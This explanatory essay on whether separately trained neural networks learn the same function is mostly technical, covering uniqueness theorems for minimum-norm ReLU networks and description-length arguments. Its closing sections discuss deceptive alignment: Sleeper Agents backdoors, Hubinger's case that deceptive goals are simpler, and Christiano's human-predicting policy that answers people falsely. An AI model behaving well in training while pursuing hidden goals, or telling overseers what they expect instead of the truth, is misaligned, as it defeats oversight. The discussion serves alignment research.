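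As the training set grew from 1,000 to 20,000 images, fewer labellings made up 90% of the results, and SGD and Bayesian sampling agreed more closely. Randomising 20% of the training labels had the opposite effect. The average error on 50 test images was then 13.4% for the trained networks and 5.8% for the Bayesian samples. Training also found the labellings of 99.3% of the Bayesian samples, but only 24.3% of the training runs ended with a labelling that appeared among those samples.

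Later tests gave conflicting results on how well random sampling predicts training. Some researchers supported the volume hypothesis, which holds that among the parameter settings that fit the data, those that generalise well occupy much more space than those that don't. But when Peleg and Hein (2024) drew weights at random until a network fit up to 32 training examples, these networks generalised worse than trained ones. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suspected that the amount of data explained the conflict. They tested networks of about 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1, on MNIST and a similar collection of clothing pictures. Drawing random weights until they fit hundreds of examples would take far too long, so they used the Wang–Landau algorithm, which flips a few weights at a time and accepts moves towards rare combinations of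 training and test accuracy more readily than moves towards common ones. Correcting for this bias gives an estimate of how many networks have each combination.

Pakman and colleagues compared training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images. The advantage of SGD over random sampling generally shrank as the training set grew. They conclude that the training algorithm matters most when data are scarce, and that the architecture's bias becomes the main influence as data accumulate. They also caution that Mingard and colleagues' argument relies on strong assumptions, such as infinite width, that don't directly apply to practical networks.

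Their study measured accuracy, however, and networks with the same accuracy can make different mistakes. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) argues that each individual solution can occupy a small volume as long as many distinct solutions generalise about equally well. So even if the volume hypothesis is true, separate runs could end at different functions.

### Parameter volume and singular learning theory

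In singular learning theory, the local learning coefficient λ describes how quickly the volume of low-loss parameter settings around a solution shrinks as the loss limit is lowered. Consider two parameters a and b, each between −½ and ½. If the loss is a², b is redundant, and the settings with a loss below 0.0001 form a strip of area 0.02. If the loss is a² + b², they form a disc of area about 0.0003. The strip is about 64 times as large as the disc, and lowering the loss limit to 0.000001 makes it more than 600 times as large. The coefficient λ is ½ in the first case and 1 in the second. Redundant directions therefore lower λ, and a Bayesian learner favours solutions with lower λ, other things being equal.

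Joar Skalse, a co-author of the MNIST comparison, argues in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* that redundant directions do not necessarily indicate a simple function. Skalse's example is a machine with 15 parameters that learns polynomials up to the fourth degree. Some coefficients are products of several parameters, and the coefficient of x⁴ is a product of five. According to Skalse, this gives x⁴ a lower λ than simpler polynomials that also fit the data, so the machine would tend to learn the more complicated solution even though the theory's assumptions hold. To explain generalisation in neural networks, the theory would also have to assume that their parameter-function map favours simple functions and that a low λ usually goes with simplicity. Skalse thinks both assumptions are probably true, but that the parameter-function map then explains generalisation without the rest of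 the theory.

Daniel Murfet, who works on the theory, was unsure which polynomial has the lower λ but agreed that one could build a machine of this kind. Murfet replied that λ measures how much information it takes to refine an almost correct parameter setting within a given model, and was never meant to be Kolmogorov complexity. The same function can therefore have a high λ in one architecture and a low λ in another. Murfet thinks the theory comes close to explaining how a model with more parameters than data can generalise at all, but agreed that it does not yet explain why neural networks in particular generalise well on natural data. Skalse accepted this as an exact statement of the criticism. Another commenter objected that Skalse relied too heavily on the similarity between SGD and sampling, since small networks that can learn modular addition sometimes memorise the examples instead.

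After this exchange, the theory gives the second premise little support. Skalse gives another example, in which valleys of zero loss cross at a single point. A random walk through the valleys would come near the crossing more often than near any other single point, but would still spend most of its time elsewhere. Similarly, the most probable outcome in the Zipf calculation has only a small part of the total probability.

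A recent theorem links simplicity to the size of the weights instead. Training often includes weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, considers transformers that apply the same layer repeatedly and store each weight as a multiple of a fixed step δ. For a function f that a program can compute, the smallest possible weight norm satisfies

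min ‖θ‖ₚᵖ / δᵖ ~ K(f) / log₂ K(f),

where θ is the list of weights and p selects the type of norm (p = 2 gives the usual sum of squares). The sign ~ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows. When all the nonzero weights have the smallest allowed size, the left side simply counts them. The logarithm appears because the position of a nonzero weight can itself carry information, about log₂ K(f) bits of it. A function with a shortest program of one million bits would need a norm of about 50,000 on this scale.

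This is a much closer connection to K than the compression experiments provide, but it concerns the best possible network, which gradient descent may not find. Musat also thinks that drawing weights from a common distribution such as a Gaussian is unlikely to reproduce the 2^(−K) prior over functions. Since the two sides agree only in the limit, the theorem does not determine which of two functions has the smaller norm when their complexities differ by a few bits.

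### Where the bias is weak or harmful

The strength and direction of the bias also depend on the network's design. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, replaced ReLU with activation functions that they optimised for each task. They defined each activation function by about 50 adjustable points, trained a network with it, tested the network on held-out data, and adjusted the points to improve the result. To measure complexity, they followed a network's output along straight lines between training examples and added up its rises and falls.

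For image classification, the learned activations helped little. Starting the search from ReLU produced a smooth variant that many practitioners already use. On 16 tables of real-world data, however, ReLU networks generally did worse than decision trees, and the learned activations closed the gap by allowing sharp changes in the output. When networks predicted a digit's value as a number instead of choosing among ten classes, the more accurate networks also computed more complex functions. On modular addition, where ReLU networks may take a long time to move from memorising examples to generalising, learned activations made training about ten times faster. Teney and colleagues conclude that a preference for simplicity works well on average but is not best for every task, and that it comes from the architecture and is not an inevitable result of SGD.

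A strong bias towards simple functions can also be a disadvantage. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) cites a 2026 result that transformers prefer simplicity so strongly that researchers can construct noisy data sets from which transformers fail to learn. The paper itself examines parity functions, which output whether an odd number of certain input bits are 1. It explains that these are hard to learn mainly because parity does not break down into simpler correlations that a network could learn first. A parity rule is short to state, so a short description does not guarantee that training will find the function easily.

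In one experiment, Teney and colleagues trained networks on pictures that each combined a handwritten digit with a photograph of an object. Either half was enough to predict the label. The ReLU network relied entirely on the digit, and its accuracy fell to 10%, the level of guessing, when the researchers made the digit uninformative. With an activation function optimised for the photographs, the same kind of network relied more on the photograph, but after long enough training it came to depend mainly on the simpler features. Whether a network relied more on the digit or the photograph therefore depended on its activation function and on when training stopped.

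## When the simplest function that fits the data is unique

The argument's third premise is that all the near-simplest functions that fit the data are the same. This premise is about functions and a complexity measure, not training, so for some measures one can prove or refute it by hand. The easiest case to examine is a tie, in which two different functions fit the data and share the lowest complexity score.

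### Polynomials of lowest degree

We can measure a polynomial's complexity by its degree. Two polynomials of degree at most d that agree on d + 1 different inputs are identical. The proof uses their difference, which has degree at most d and is zero at all d + 1 inputs. Each zero r contributes a factor (x − r), and a nonzero polynomial with d + 1 such factors has degree at least d + 1, so the difference must be zero everywhere.

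Some polynomial of degree at most n − 1 passes through any n points with different inputs. Only one does, because two different polynomials of degree at most n − 1 can agree on at most n − 1 inputs. It is therefore the only polynomial of lowest degree that fits the points. For the four points (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 3), it is x(x − 1)/2. Learners that return the lowest-degree polynomial that fits the same data therefore agree on every input, including inputs far from the data.

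Only one polynomial of degree three or less fits the four points. If degree four counts as near-simplest, infinitely many more fit, because one can add any multiple of x(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3), which is zero at all four inputs and can be arbitrarily large between them.

### Strictly convex norms

A norm is strictly convex if the average of two different functions with the same norm always has a smaller norm. Suppose two different functions fit the data and share the lowest norm. Their average also fits, because the average of two correct outputs is the correct output. But the average has a smaller norm, which contradicts the assumption that theirs was the lowest. So at most one function that fits the data has the lowest norm.

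This is why the average of the two bits was simpler than either single-bit rule in the three-bit example. If complexity is instead the sum of the absolute weights, which is not a strictly convex norm, both rules and their average score 1, so the tie remains.

The Euclidean norm also limits how much the near-simplest functions can differ. For any f and g,

‖(f − g)/2‖² = (‖f‖² + ‖g‖²)/2 − ‖(f + g)/2‖².

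Let m be the lowest norm of any function that fits. If f and g both fit and their squared norms exceed m² by at most δ, the right-hand side is at most δ, so ‖f − g‖ is at most 2√δ. For example, if both squared norms are within 1% of m², the norm of their difference is at most 20% of m.

This reasoning applies to any model whose output is a weighted sum of fixed features, f(x) = w₁φ₁(x) + w₂φ₂(x) + …. The number of features can be infinite, as long as the squared weights have a finite sum. Kernel methods, an older family of learning algorithms, are models of this type. Joshi, Vardi and Srebro (2023), in *Noisy Interpolation Learning with Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks*, note that these methods amount to linear prediction with the smallest Euclidean norm.

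Some infinitely wide networks behave in the same way. If the starting weights have a suitable scale, training can fit the data while moving each parameter so little that the hidden units hardly change. The output then depends almost linearly on the parameter changes, and gradient descent fits the data with the smallest possible correction to the starting function. That correction is unique for a given starting function, but two seeds give two starting functions, so the final functions can still differ unless the starting output is zero everywhere.

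Ordinary networks do change their hidden units during training, so the average of two parameter settings that fit the data may not fit it. For example, two ReLU units with incoming weights of 1 and −1 and outgoing weights of 1 compute |x|. Swapping the units gives incoming weights of −1 and 1 and leaves the function unchanged. But the average of the two settings has incoming weights of zero, so it outputs 0 for every x. One can average the functions instead of the parameters, but the smallest parameter norm needed to compute a function need not be strictly convex.

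A network with only one ReLU unit is an exception because its minimum-norm solution is unique. *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026) shows that finding this solution is a convex problem. The unit cannot output a negative number, so its best output for a zero or negative target is 0. Positive targets fix the weighted sum exactly, while the others only require it not to be positive. If two sets of weights meet these conditions, so does their average, and strict convexity then leaves only one minimum.

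### The cost of bending

With one input and one hidden layer, a ReLU network computes a chain of straight segments:

f(x) = ax + c + Σ vₖ max(0, wₖx + bₖ)

The line ax + c is a skip connection, a path from input to output that bypasses the hidden units. Suppose there is no penalty on this line, and the penalty on the rest of the network is half the sum of the squares of the weights vₖ and wₖ. This penalty excludes the biases, as weight decay commonly does in practice.

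Each unit puts a kink in the function at x = −b/w, where the slope changes by v|w|. Rescaling a unit changes v and w but not their product, and (v² + w²)/2 is smallest when |v| = |w|, where it equals |vw|. For a given function, the smallest possible sum of (v² + w²)/2 over the units is therefore the function's total change of slope, with increases and decreases both counted as positive.

Joining the same four points, (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 3), with straight lines gives slopes of 0, 1 and 2. The kinks at x = 1 and x = 2 each have size 1, for a total of 2. The function max(0, 2x − 3) also passes through all four points. It stays at 0 until x = 1.5 and then rises with slope 2, so its single kink has size 2. The two functions are equally simple when measured by total kink size, but they differ at every input strictly between 1 and 2. At x = 1.5, for example, the first outputs 0.5 and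 the second outputs 0.

Any function that fits the data has an average slope of 0 between the first two points and 2 between the last two, so its slope must rise by at least 2. The minimum total change in slope is therefore 2, and every fitting function whose slope rises from 0 to 2 without ever falling achieves it.

*Ridgeless Interpolation with Shallow ReLU Networks in 1D* (Hanin, 2021) describes all the minimum-cost functions for any data set with one input variable. For these four points, the functions must follow the straight lines up to x = 1 and from x = 2 onwards. In between, they can follow any chain of segments whose slope never decreases, as long as it lies between max(0, 2x − 3) and x − 1. There are infinitely many such functions, with any number of kinks, and their outputs at x = 1.5 take every value from 0 to 0.5.

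Functions that tie for simplest can still be nearly identical. Hanin also proved that if the data are m evenly spaced samples, on the interval from 0 to 1, of a function whose slope is never steeper than L, every simplest function that fits them stays within 2L/m of it. With L = 1 and 100 samples, any two of these simplest functions differ by at most 0.04, so they are ε-equivalent on the whole interval, including on rare inputs. This guarantee depends on every input being close to a training example, which is hard to arrange when inputs have many dimensions. An equally fine grid in ten dimensions would need 10²⁰ examples.

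### Breaking the tie

Adding the biases to the penalty changes a unit's contribution from |vw| to |v|√(w² + b²). Since the kink is at x = −b/w, this contribution equals the size of the kink times √(1 + x²). The total penalty is now √2 + √5, or about 3.65, for the dot-joining function and 2√3.25, or about 3.61, for the single-kink function.

All the functions that tied before have slope changes adding up to 2, and to reach the last point, their kinks must have an average position of 1.5, weighted by size. Because √(1 + x²) bends upwards, a single kink at 1.5 has a lower penalty than kinks of the same total size spread out around 1.5.

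Another modification raises the size of each kink to a power p between 0 and 1 before adding, which gives an ℓp penalty. This penalty is smaller for one large kink than for two small ones with the same total size. With p = ½, it is 1 + 1 = 2 for the dot-joining function and √2 for the single-kink function.

| Measure | Joining the dots | Single kink at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Total change of slope | 2 | 2 |
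| Total change of slope, weighted by √(1 + x²) | 3.65 | 3.61 |
| ℓp cost with p = ½ | 2 | 1.41 |
| Number of kinks | 2 | 1 |

Other functions may have a penalty only slightly above the unique minimum. When the penalty includes the biases, the dot-joining function's penalty is only about 1.2% above the minimum, so a definition of "near-simplest" that allows penalties up to 2% above it would include both functions. Moving all four points 100 units to the right raises both penalties to about 203 and shrinks the gap to about two ten-millionths. The single-kink function is still the only minimum, but a procedure would have to minimise the penalty almost perfectly to distinguish it from the dot-joining function.

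Different measures of simplicity can also have different unique minima, so procedures can disagree even if each one gives the same function every time. At x = 1.5, the lowest-degree polynomial through the four points outputs 0.375. The natural cubic spline is the curve through those points with the smallest total squared second derivative, and it outputs 0.35. It is unique for the same reason as other strictly convex minima. The bias-penalised network outputs 0.

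### Uniqueness theorems for one input

The bias penalty removes every tie of this kind. In *Penalising the biases in norm regularisation enforces sparsity*, Boursier and Flammarion (2023) proved that, for any data with a one-dimensional input, exactly one function fits the data with the smallest penalty. Their theorem requires a single hidden layer of ReLU units, an unpenalised skip connection and enough units to reach the minimum. They treat the problem as choosing a slope at each data point in sequence, and show that only one sequence of slopes minimises the penalty.

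This minimum often has the fewest kinks of any function that fits. Boursier and Flammarion proved that it does unless six or more consecutive data points bend the same way, and they gave a counterexample with six such points. The four-point data have too few points for this exception, and only one function with a single kink fits them, so that function is the minimum.

Boursier and Flammarion also trained networks with 200 hidden units under a weak penalty. When the penalty included the biases, the learned function had two kinks, the fewest that could fit the data. When the penalty left out the biases, the kinks were scattered, so one corner became almost smooth and an extra kink appeared elsewhere. With small starting weights, however, both penalties produced few kinks. They attribute this to an implicit penalty on the biases that comes from training itself, so the choice of explicit penalty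 may matter less in practice than in the theorem.

Drabik, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal-Norm Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Classification*, proved a similar result for classifiers that must output at least 1 on one label and at most −1 on the other. When the penalty includes the biases, the minimum-norm classifier is unique if the labels switch at least three times along the input line and a condition on where zero lies is met. This classifier has exactly one kink in each stretch of same-label examples, except the two outermost, which have none. Without the bias penalty, there are in general infinitely many minimum-norm classifiers.

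Training with a weak penalty removes most of these ties. Drabik and colleagues studied the logistic loss, which keeps falling as correct outputs grow, even after every label is right. At the minimum of this loss plus the penalty, all the kinks in a same-label stretch must lie between the same two neighbouring training inputs. Most of the tied classifiers do not meet this condition, so they cannot be the limit of these minima as the penalty shrinks to zero.

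In *Global Minimizers of ℓ^p-Regularized Objectives Yield the Sparsest ReLU Neural Networks*, Nakhleh and Nowak (2025) proved that the function minimizing an ℓp penalty is unique for all but finitely many values of p between 0 and 1. Their networks also have one input, one hidden layer and an unpenalized skip connection, but here the biases are unpenalized too. When p is below a threshold that depends on the data, the minimizing function also has the fewest possible kinks. Every minimizing function has the smallest possible total change of slope, so the ℓp penalty selects from the functions in Hanin's description.

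In the proof, the possible slopes within a stretch of data that bends one way form a cube. The ℓp cost is strictly concave on this cube, so its minimum must be at a corner, which leaves finitely many candidates. Two candidates with different sets of kink sizes can have equal costs at only a few values of p. Candidates with the same set of sizes have equal costs at every p, and the theorem counts them as one solution.

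Symmetric data can produce this kind of tie. The points (−2, 4), (−1, 1), (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 4) lie on the parabola x². A function with successive slopes of −3, −1 and 3 fits them, and so does its mirror image, with slopes of −3, 1 and 3. Both have one kink of size 2 and one of size 4, and no function that fits has a lower ℓp cost for any p between 0 and 1. At x = 0.5, the first function outputs −0.5 and the second outputs 0.5.

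With the bias penalty, the simplest function that fits these five points is unique. Its mirror image would fit them too and be just as simple, so the function must be its own mirror image. Its slopes are −3, 0 and 3, and it outputs 0 at x = 0.5.

### Two inputs, or no free line

*Exploring the Loss Landscape of Regularized Neural Networks via Convex Duality* (Kim, Mishkin and Pilanci, 2024) shows that Boursier and Flammarion's theorem fails if the network has two inputs or lacks the free skip connection. The two-input example again has four data points. The required output is 1 at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and −1 at (0, 1) and (0, −1). The functions 1 − 2|y| and −1 + 2|x| both fit. Each needs two ReLU units, which each add 2 to the penalty, for a total of 4, even when the penalty includes the biases.

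No simpler function fits the data. For any function that fits, the sum of the outputs at the two points labelled 1 minus the sum at the two points labelled −1 is 4. The free linear part cancels out of this difference, and each ReLU unit contributes at most its own complexity to it, so the units' total complexity must be at least 4.

At the origin, the two functions output 1 and −1. If the sign of the output is the predicted label, they predict opposite labels wherever x and y are both between −½ and ½. Mixtures of the two also fit at a cost of 4, so there are infinitely many minima, and their outputs at the origin range from −1 to 1. If the required outputs change, the tie remains unless the four points then lie on a plane, because the unpenalized linear part absorbs the rest of the change.

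For the case with no skip connection, Kim and colleagues studied one-input data with two points, (−√3, 1) and (√3, 1). The constant function 1 now has a penalty of 1, because the network must use a hidden unit to produce it. The function ¼[max(0, 1 + √3x) + max(0, 1 − √3x)] also fits the data with a penalty of 1, but it outputs 0.5 at x = 0 and rises without limit beyond the data points. When they trained small networks on a weakly penalised version of this problem, some runs got stuck at worse solutions, while others found different optimal solutions.

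*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* reports a similar outcome from another small experiment, in which gradient descent trained networks with two ReLU units to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1. Different random starts led to six distinct solutions in two families, and the two families computed different functions. All six had the same number of units, so a measure that counts units could not distinguish them.

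Kim and colleagues conjecture that data sets with ties have measure zero, which would mean that data drawn from a continuous distribution almost never produce an exact tie. Even if this is true, near-ties would remain. Moving the two points on the x-axis out to (1.01, 0) and (−1.01, 0) lowers the cost of the function that depends on x to about 3.96 and leaves the other function's cost at 4. The costs differ by 1%, but the functions still output −1 and 1 at the origin.

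Whether the simplest function is unique therefore depends on both the complexity measure and the data set. The four points on a line have one simplest function or infinitely many, depending on whether the measure counts biases. With the same bias penalty and skip connection, the minimum is always unique for one-input data but may not be for two-input data. The third premise does not follow in general from preferring simple functions, so anyone who relies on it has to show that it holds for their measure and data.

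### Training and deeper networks

Even when the minimum is unique, training may not reach it. Drabik and colleagues trained classifiers from 60 seeds in each of several settings and compared the final loss with the exact minimum. Networks with a skip connection consistently reached the minimum or came close. Without one, the best runs reached the minimum, but the average run usually ended well above it, even though the skip connection does not change which functions are optimal.

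Separate runs can also agree on a function that does not have the lowest norm. In *Learning a Neuron by a Shallow ReLU Network*, Chistikov, Englert and Lazić (2023) studied data labelled by a single "teacher" ReLU unit, with every input less than 45° from the teacher's weights. They analysed gradient flow, an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps. As the starting weights shrink towards zero, the learned function approaches the teacher's function, whatever the network's width. But for some arrangements of the inputs, another network fits the data with a smaller norm. Training instead minimises the rank of the weights, meaning here that all the active hidden units point in the same direction.

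There may be no norm-like measure that training always minimises. Chistikov and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Vardi and Shamir that no non-trivial penalty exactly describes the solutions that gradient training selects in regression, even for a network with one ReLU unit.

Much less is known about deep networks. Kim and colleagues extended part of their analysis to networks built from parallel three-layer branches, where the first-layer weights of a minimum can point in only finitely many directions. This does not show that the minimum is unique, and they leave open which architecture would guarantee uniqueness with many inputs. Nakhleh and Nowak proved that small values of p give the sparsest networks for any number of inputs, but they proved uniqueness only for networks with one input.

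*Sufficient Conditions for Stability of Minimum-Norm Interpolating Deep ReLU Networks* (2026) studies a related question, whether a deep minimum-norm network keeps its predictions when the training data change slightly. It gives conditions under which this holds and constructs a minimum-norm network for which it fails. In September 2026, Drabik and colleagues still listed extending the exact theory to many inputs and deeper networks as a next step. It is still unknown whether typical training data leave a deep network with one minimum-norm function or many.

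## Simple functions that fit the same data and differ elsewhere

When complexity is measured by description length, one can easily check whether near-simplest functions can differ by changing a simple function's output on one input and counting the extra bits. Functions that follow different rules can also happen to agree on the training data, and an unintended rule may be as short as the one the developers intended, or shorter.

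### The price of an exception

Let f be a function that outputs one bit, and let f′ match f on every input except x, where it outputs the opposite bit. One can build a program for f′ from a shortest program for f, a shortest description of x, and a fixed instruction: run f, and flip the result if the input is x. The shortest program for f′ cannot be longer than this one, so

K(f changed at x) ≤ K(f) + K(x) + c.

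Here c is the length of the fixed instruction, which depends on the programming language but not on f or x. The sum assumes that each program marks its own end. If f has more than two possible outputs, the program must also specify the new output at x. Changing f′ at x gives back f, so K(f) is at most K(f′) + K(x) + c. The two complexities therefore differ by at most K(x) + c bits, and either function may be simpler.

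Most inputs have no short description. Fewer than 2⁹⁰ programs are shorter than 90 bits, so fewer than one in a thousand of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible 100-bit inputs has a description that short. A typical 100-bit input takes about 100 bits to describe, so if the fixed instruction takes 50 bits, an exception at that input adds about 150 bits. For a function that takes a billion bits to describe, that is an increase of 0.000015%. If "near-simplest" allows an increase of one part in a million, that leaves 1,000 extra bits, enough to list about nine typical exceptions. The third premise of the argument from simplicity to sameness is that all near-simplest functions that fit the data are the same. For description length, this premise fails unless "near" means within a very small number of bits.

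Exceptions take the fewest bits to specify at inputs with short descriptions. "A hundred zeros" might take ten bits, which brings the total down to about 60 bits. An exception can also cover a whole class of inputs, such as every input that begins with twenty 1s. This class contains 2⁸⁰ inputs, but it takes far fewer bits to describe than a typical member does. If all inputs are equally likely, about one in a million falls into this class.

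With realistic data, common inputs usually have short descriptions. If a short program can compute the distribution, an input with probability p can be described in about log₂(1/p) bits plus the length of that program. But training data are likely to include common inputs and so rule out exceptions there. Exceptions that add little to the length of a function's description are most likely to remain possible at inputs that are rare but easy to describe, such as a completely black photograph or a message that repeats one letter a thousand times.

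### Why a few bits can matter

An exception that adds 150 bits to a billion-bit function barely lengthens it, but under a prior that gives a K-bit function a weight of 2^(−K), it divides the weight by 2¹⁵⁰, or about 10⁴⁵. This ratio is the same however long the original function is. A learner that draws functions from such a prior would almost never return the one with this particular exception.

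There are many possible exceptions, but as with the seven-bit functions discussed earlier, their combined weight depends on how many bits it takes to have an exception at all. If each exception takes about K(x) + c bits, Kraft's inequality, a standard result about codes, limits their total weight to about 2^(−c) times the weight of f. With c = 50 this is about one part in 10¹⁵, but nobody knows c for real networks.

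Gradient descent also does not steer a network towards an exception that would not lower the training loss, because each step moves the parameters in a direction that lowers that loss. A ReLU unit that outputs zero on every training example has no effect on the loss, so its gradient is zero and only weight decay changes its parameters. If weight decay removes 0.001% of each weight per step, a million steps shrink the weights to about 0.005% of their original size. An exception would therefore have to remain from the random starting parameters or arise as a side effect of changes that do lower the training loss.

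An experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, which Belrose and Pope discuss in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), supports this reply. They added a loss term that rewarded a classifier for mistakes on held-out data. The resulting networks fitted the training data almost perfectly but did little better than chance on new test data. Many had parameters close to those of a normally trained network, which reached 98.5% test accuracy, so ordinary training avoided bad solutions that were nearby. But these bad solutions were wrong on about half of all inputs, whereas a function with a single rare exception would have had the same 98.5% accuracy as the normally trained network.

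Training may also fail to remove an exception that earlier training built. In the comments on Belrose and Pope's essay, Hubinger cited the Sleeper Agents experiments, in which researchers trained language models to behave badly when a trigger appeared and then gave them safety training. The safety training removed the behaviour from small models but not from large ones. Alex Turner objected that the researchers had trained the behaviour in deliberately, so the result did not show that it would arise by itself. Both points fit the gradient argument, because training on inputs without the trigger does little directly to create or remove the exception.

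### What Solomonoff's theorem covers

Ray Solomonoff, a founder of algorithmic information theory, studied an ideal predictor that considers every program and gives shorter ones more weight. His theorem limits this predictor's total error but does not necessarily rule out errors on rare inputs.

A simple version of the limit applies when the true rule f gives each input a definite one-bit answer. Suppose the predictor gives each function g an initial weight of 2^(−K(g)), always answers with the bit that has more of the remaining weight, and then discards the functions that got the answer wrong. Whenever the predictor makes a mistake, at least half of the remaining weight was on the wrong answer and is discarded. The total weight starts at no more than 1 and never falls below 2^(−K(f)), because f is never discarded. The predictor can therefore make at most K(f) mistakes, however many inputs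 it sees.

Solomonoff's theorem, published in 1978, also covers sequences with random elements. If a computable probability distribution μ generates a sequence of bits, then

Σₜ E[(Mₜ − μₜ)²] ≤ (ln 2 / 2) · K(μ),

where Mₜ is the predicted probability that the next bit is 1, μₜ is the true probability, and E averages over the sequences that μ generates. For a μ with a 1,000-bit description, the total squared error over an infinite sequence is at most about 347.

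The sum includes only the predictions the predictor has to make. If x never comes up, no data distinguish f from f′, and the ratio of their weights never changes. The theorem also bounds only the number of mistakes, not when they happen. For a rule with a billion-bit description, it allows up to a billion mistakes, and one may come after a trillion correct answers.

Suppose f′ is the true rule, and the predictor first sees x after years of inputs on which f and f′ agree. It will give f's answer a probability close to 1, and that answer is wrong. This counts as a single mistake, so it fits easily within the limit even if it is the only mistake that matters.

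The theorem has a similar consequence for homogeneity. As two Solomonoff predictors based on different programming languages see more of the same data sequence, their predictions converge along that sequence but can still differ on inputs outside it. The predictors are also uncomputable, and computable approximations to them do not always converge even on the data they share.

### Different rules that agree in training

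Instead of learning the intended rule with an exception, a network can learn a different rule that agrees with the intended one on the training data. Hubinger describes an agent trained to collect a coin in the video game CoinRun. The coin was always at the right-hand edge of the level during training, and the agent learned to go right instead of to get the coin. Both rules are simple, and they produce the same behavior unless the coin is moved, so training could not distinguish them.

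Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, studied a harder case in which developers train a network to answer questions. The intended network, which he calls the intended policy, answers honestly, using everything it represents about the world. Another network, the instrumental policy, predicts what a human would say and gives that answer. The two give the same answers if the training questions are ones that people answer correctly, but they differ when people would be wrong. For example, a camera might replay an old recording of a closed door when the door is actually open. If the network represents both the open door and the recording, and someone asks whether the door is closed, the intended policy says that it is open, while the instrumental policy says that it is closed.

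Many people expect the honest answerer to be simpler, because "answer as well as you can" is a short instruction. In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, Christiano reports that a large fraction of optimistic machine-learning researchers expect to find a strategy that makes sufficiently capable models generalise as intended. Christiano avoided relying on this, fearing that training would produce the human predictor instead, but also disagreed with researchers who dismissed the whole approach. Before concluding that the problem is hard, Christiano wanted to find the simplest case in which it is hard.

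The instruction "answer honestly" is short only for someone who already knows what the words in the questions mean. The honest answerer and the human predictor both need a detailed model of the world. If that model covers people, it already contains most of what is needed to predict their answers, and the human predictor can output that prediction directly. The honest answerer has to translate the network's internal representation into natural language. A direct translation would have to encode the meanings of many words, and much of that information cannot be compressed. Christiano was unsure whether the honest answerer could be represented more compactly.

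Human mistakes in the training data also favour the human predictor, because it can fit them and the honest answerer cannot. If the honest answerer starts with a 1,000-bit advantage and each mistaken label reduces that advantage by 10 bits, it is gone after 100 mistakes. If developers keep collecting data with some uncorrected errors, training will eventually favour the human predictor, however large the honest answerer's initial advantage was.

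A related problem arises if the network represents the world in different terms from people. In *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, Christiano considers a network that must translate its representation into human concepts such as "tree". The simplest translation might generate a video of the scene and then work out which state of the world, in human terms, could have produced it. This gives the right answer for most scenes, but for the door with the replayed recording it would give the same wrong answer as a person watching the screen.

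### A training method with two heads

Christiano proposed a training method that might make the honest answerer simpler to specify, and Hubinger worked out a version of it. The network has two output stages, or heads, on top of a shared world model. The method draws one set of parameters, θ₁, from the usual prior, then draws the rest, θ₂, on the condition that the heads agree on every question a human would understand.

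In the hoped-for result, one head answers honestly and the other predicts the human. θ₁ contains both heads and all of the world model except the part that describes the human, which is in θ₂. The heads agree on questions the human understands only if θ₂ describes the human accurately enough. Requiring them to agree therefore provides much of the information needed to specify the human, and the bits this saves can offset the bits needed to specify the honest head.

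The main competitor is a network in which both heads predict the human. It meets the condition trivially, at a cost of about W, the complexity of the whole world model. The hoped-for network costs about

W + (honest head) + (test of whether the human understands) − S,

where S is the complexity of the simplest θ₂ that makes the heads agree. Suppose the honest head takes 300,000 bits and the test takes 100,000. If nothing simpler than a million-bit description of the human makes the heads agree, the honest network wins by 600,000 bits. But if some shortcut of 200,000 bits makes them agree, it loses by 200,000.

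One commenter doubted that the condition would help. If θ₁ fixes the shared world model and θ₂ fills in the heads, requiring agreement means drawing the same function twice, which squares its probability. A function with probability 2^(−10) is four times as likely as one with probability 2^(−12), and squaring both probabilities makes it sixteen times as likely. The method would then only strengthen the existing preference, so separate runs would become more alike but no more honest. Hubinger replied that θ₁ can also be set up as hoped, leaving θ₂ to specify the human. The discussion did not settle whether the savings would be large enough.

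### The argument that deceptive goals are simpler

Hubinger's case for expecting deception applies the same kind of comparison to goals. A deceptively aligned network, in his terms, has a long-term goal of its own and behaves well in training because doing so will help it to pursue that goal later. It gives the same outputs as an honest network throughout training, but may differ from it on a rare input that offers a real opportunity to pursue its own goal. Assuming low path dependence, so that the route of training matters little, his argument has five premises:

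1. Training is so thorough that a network can do well only if it fully understands what the developers want.
2. Such a network consists of a world model, a procedure for finding ways to achieve a goal, and the goal itself, and its complexity is the sum of the three.
3. The world model and the procedure are equally complex in honest and deceptive networks.
4. The simplest goal that leads to deception is shorter than the intended goal, and shorter than a reliable pointer to it.
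5. Training favours simplicity strongly enough for this difference to decide the result.

The fourth premise is the main one. An honest network must contain either the full intended goal or a pointer, which is an instruction to find out what the developers want and do it. Hubinger thinks a pointer is simpler but still hard to get exactly right, because it might instead refer to what a particular person says or to a value stored in a computer. A deceptive network can have any long-term goal, such as collecting gold coins or paperclips. If the intended goal takes 10,000 bits and the simplest long-term goal takes 20, the deceptive network has an advantage of 9,980 bits over one that contains the full goal. This advantage grows as the intended goal becomes more complex.

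Hubinger described alignment as some number of bits "underwater", meaning that the honest network starts with a disadvantage that developers must overcome. A 10-bit gap corresponds to odds of about a thousand to one, which he thought a fairly simple method might overcome. A 10,000-bit gap might require developers to change training fundamentally. He did not know how large the gap was.

Hubinger also gives a reason to doubt the fifth premise. A deceptive network has to work out that good behaviour serves its goal, so it needs more computation than an honest one. A bias towards fast computation would therefore favour honesty. But he expects developers to move away from such a bias, because it makes networks generalise badly. His evidence is that when researchers trained language models of different sizes to translate, the models just large enough to fit the training data performed worst on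 test data, and larger ones did better.

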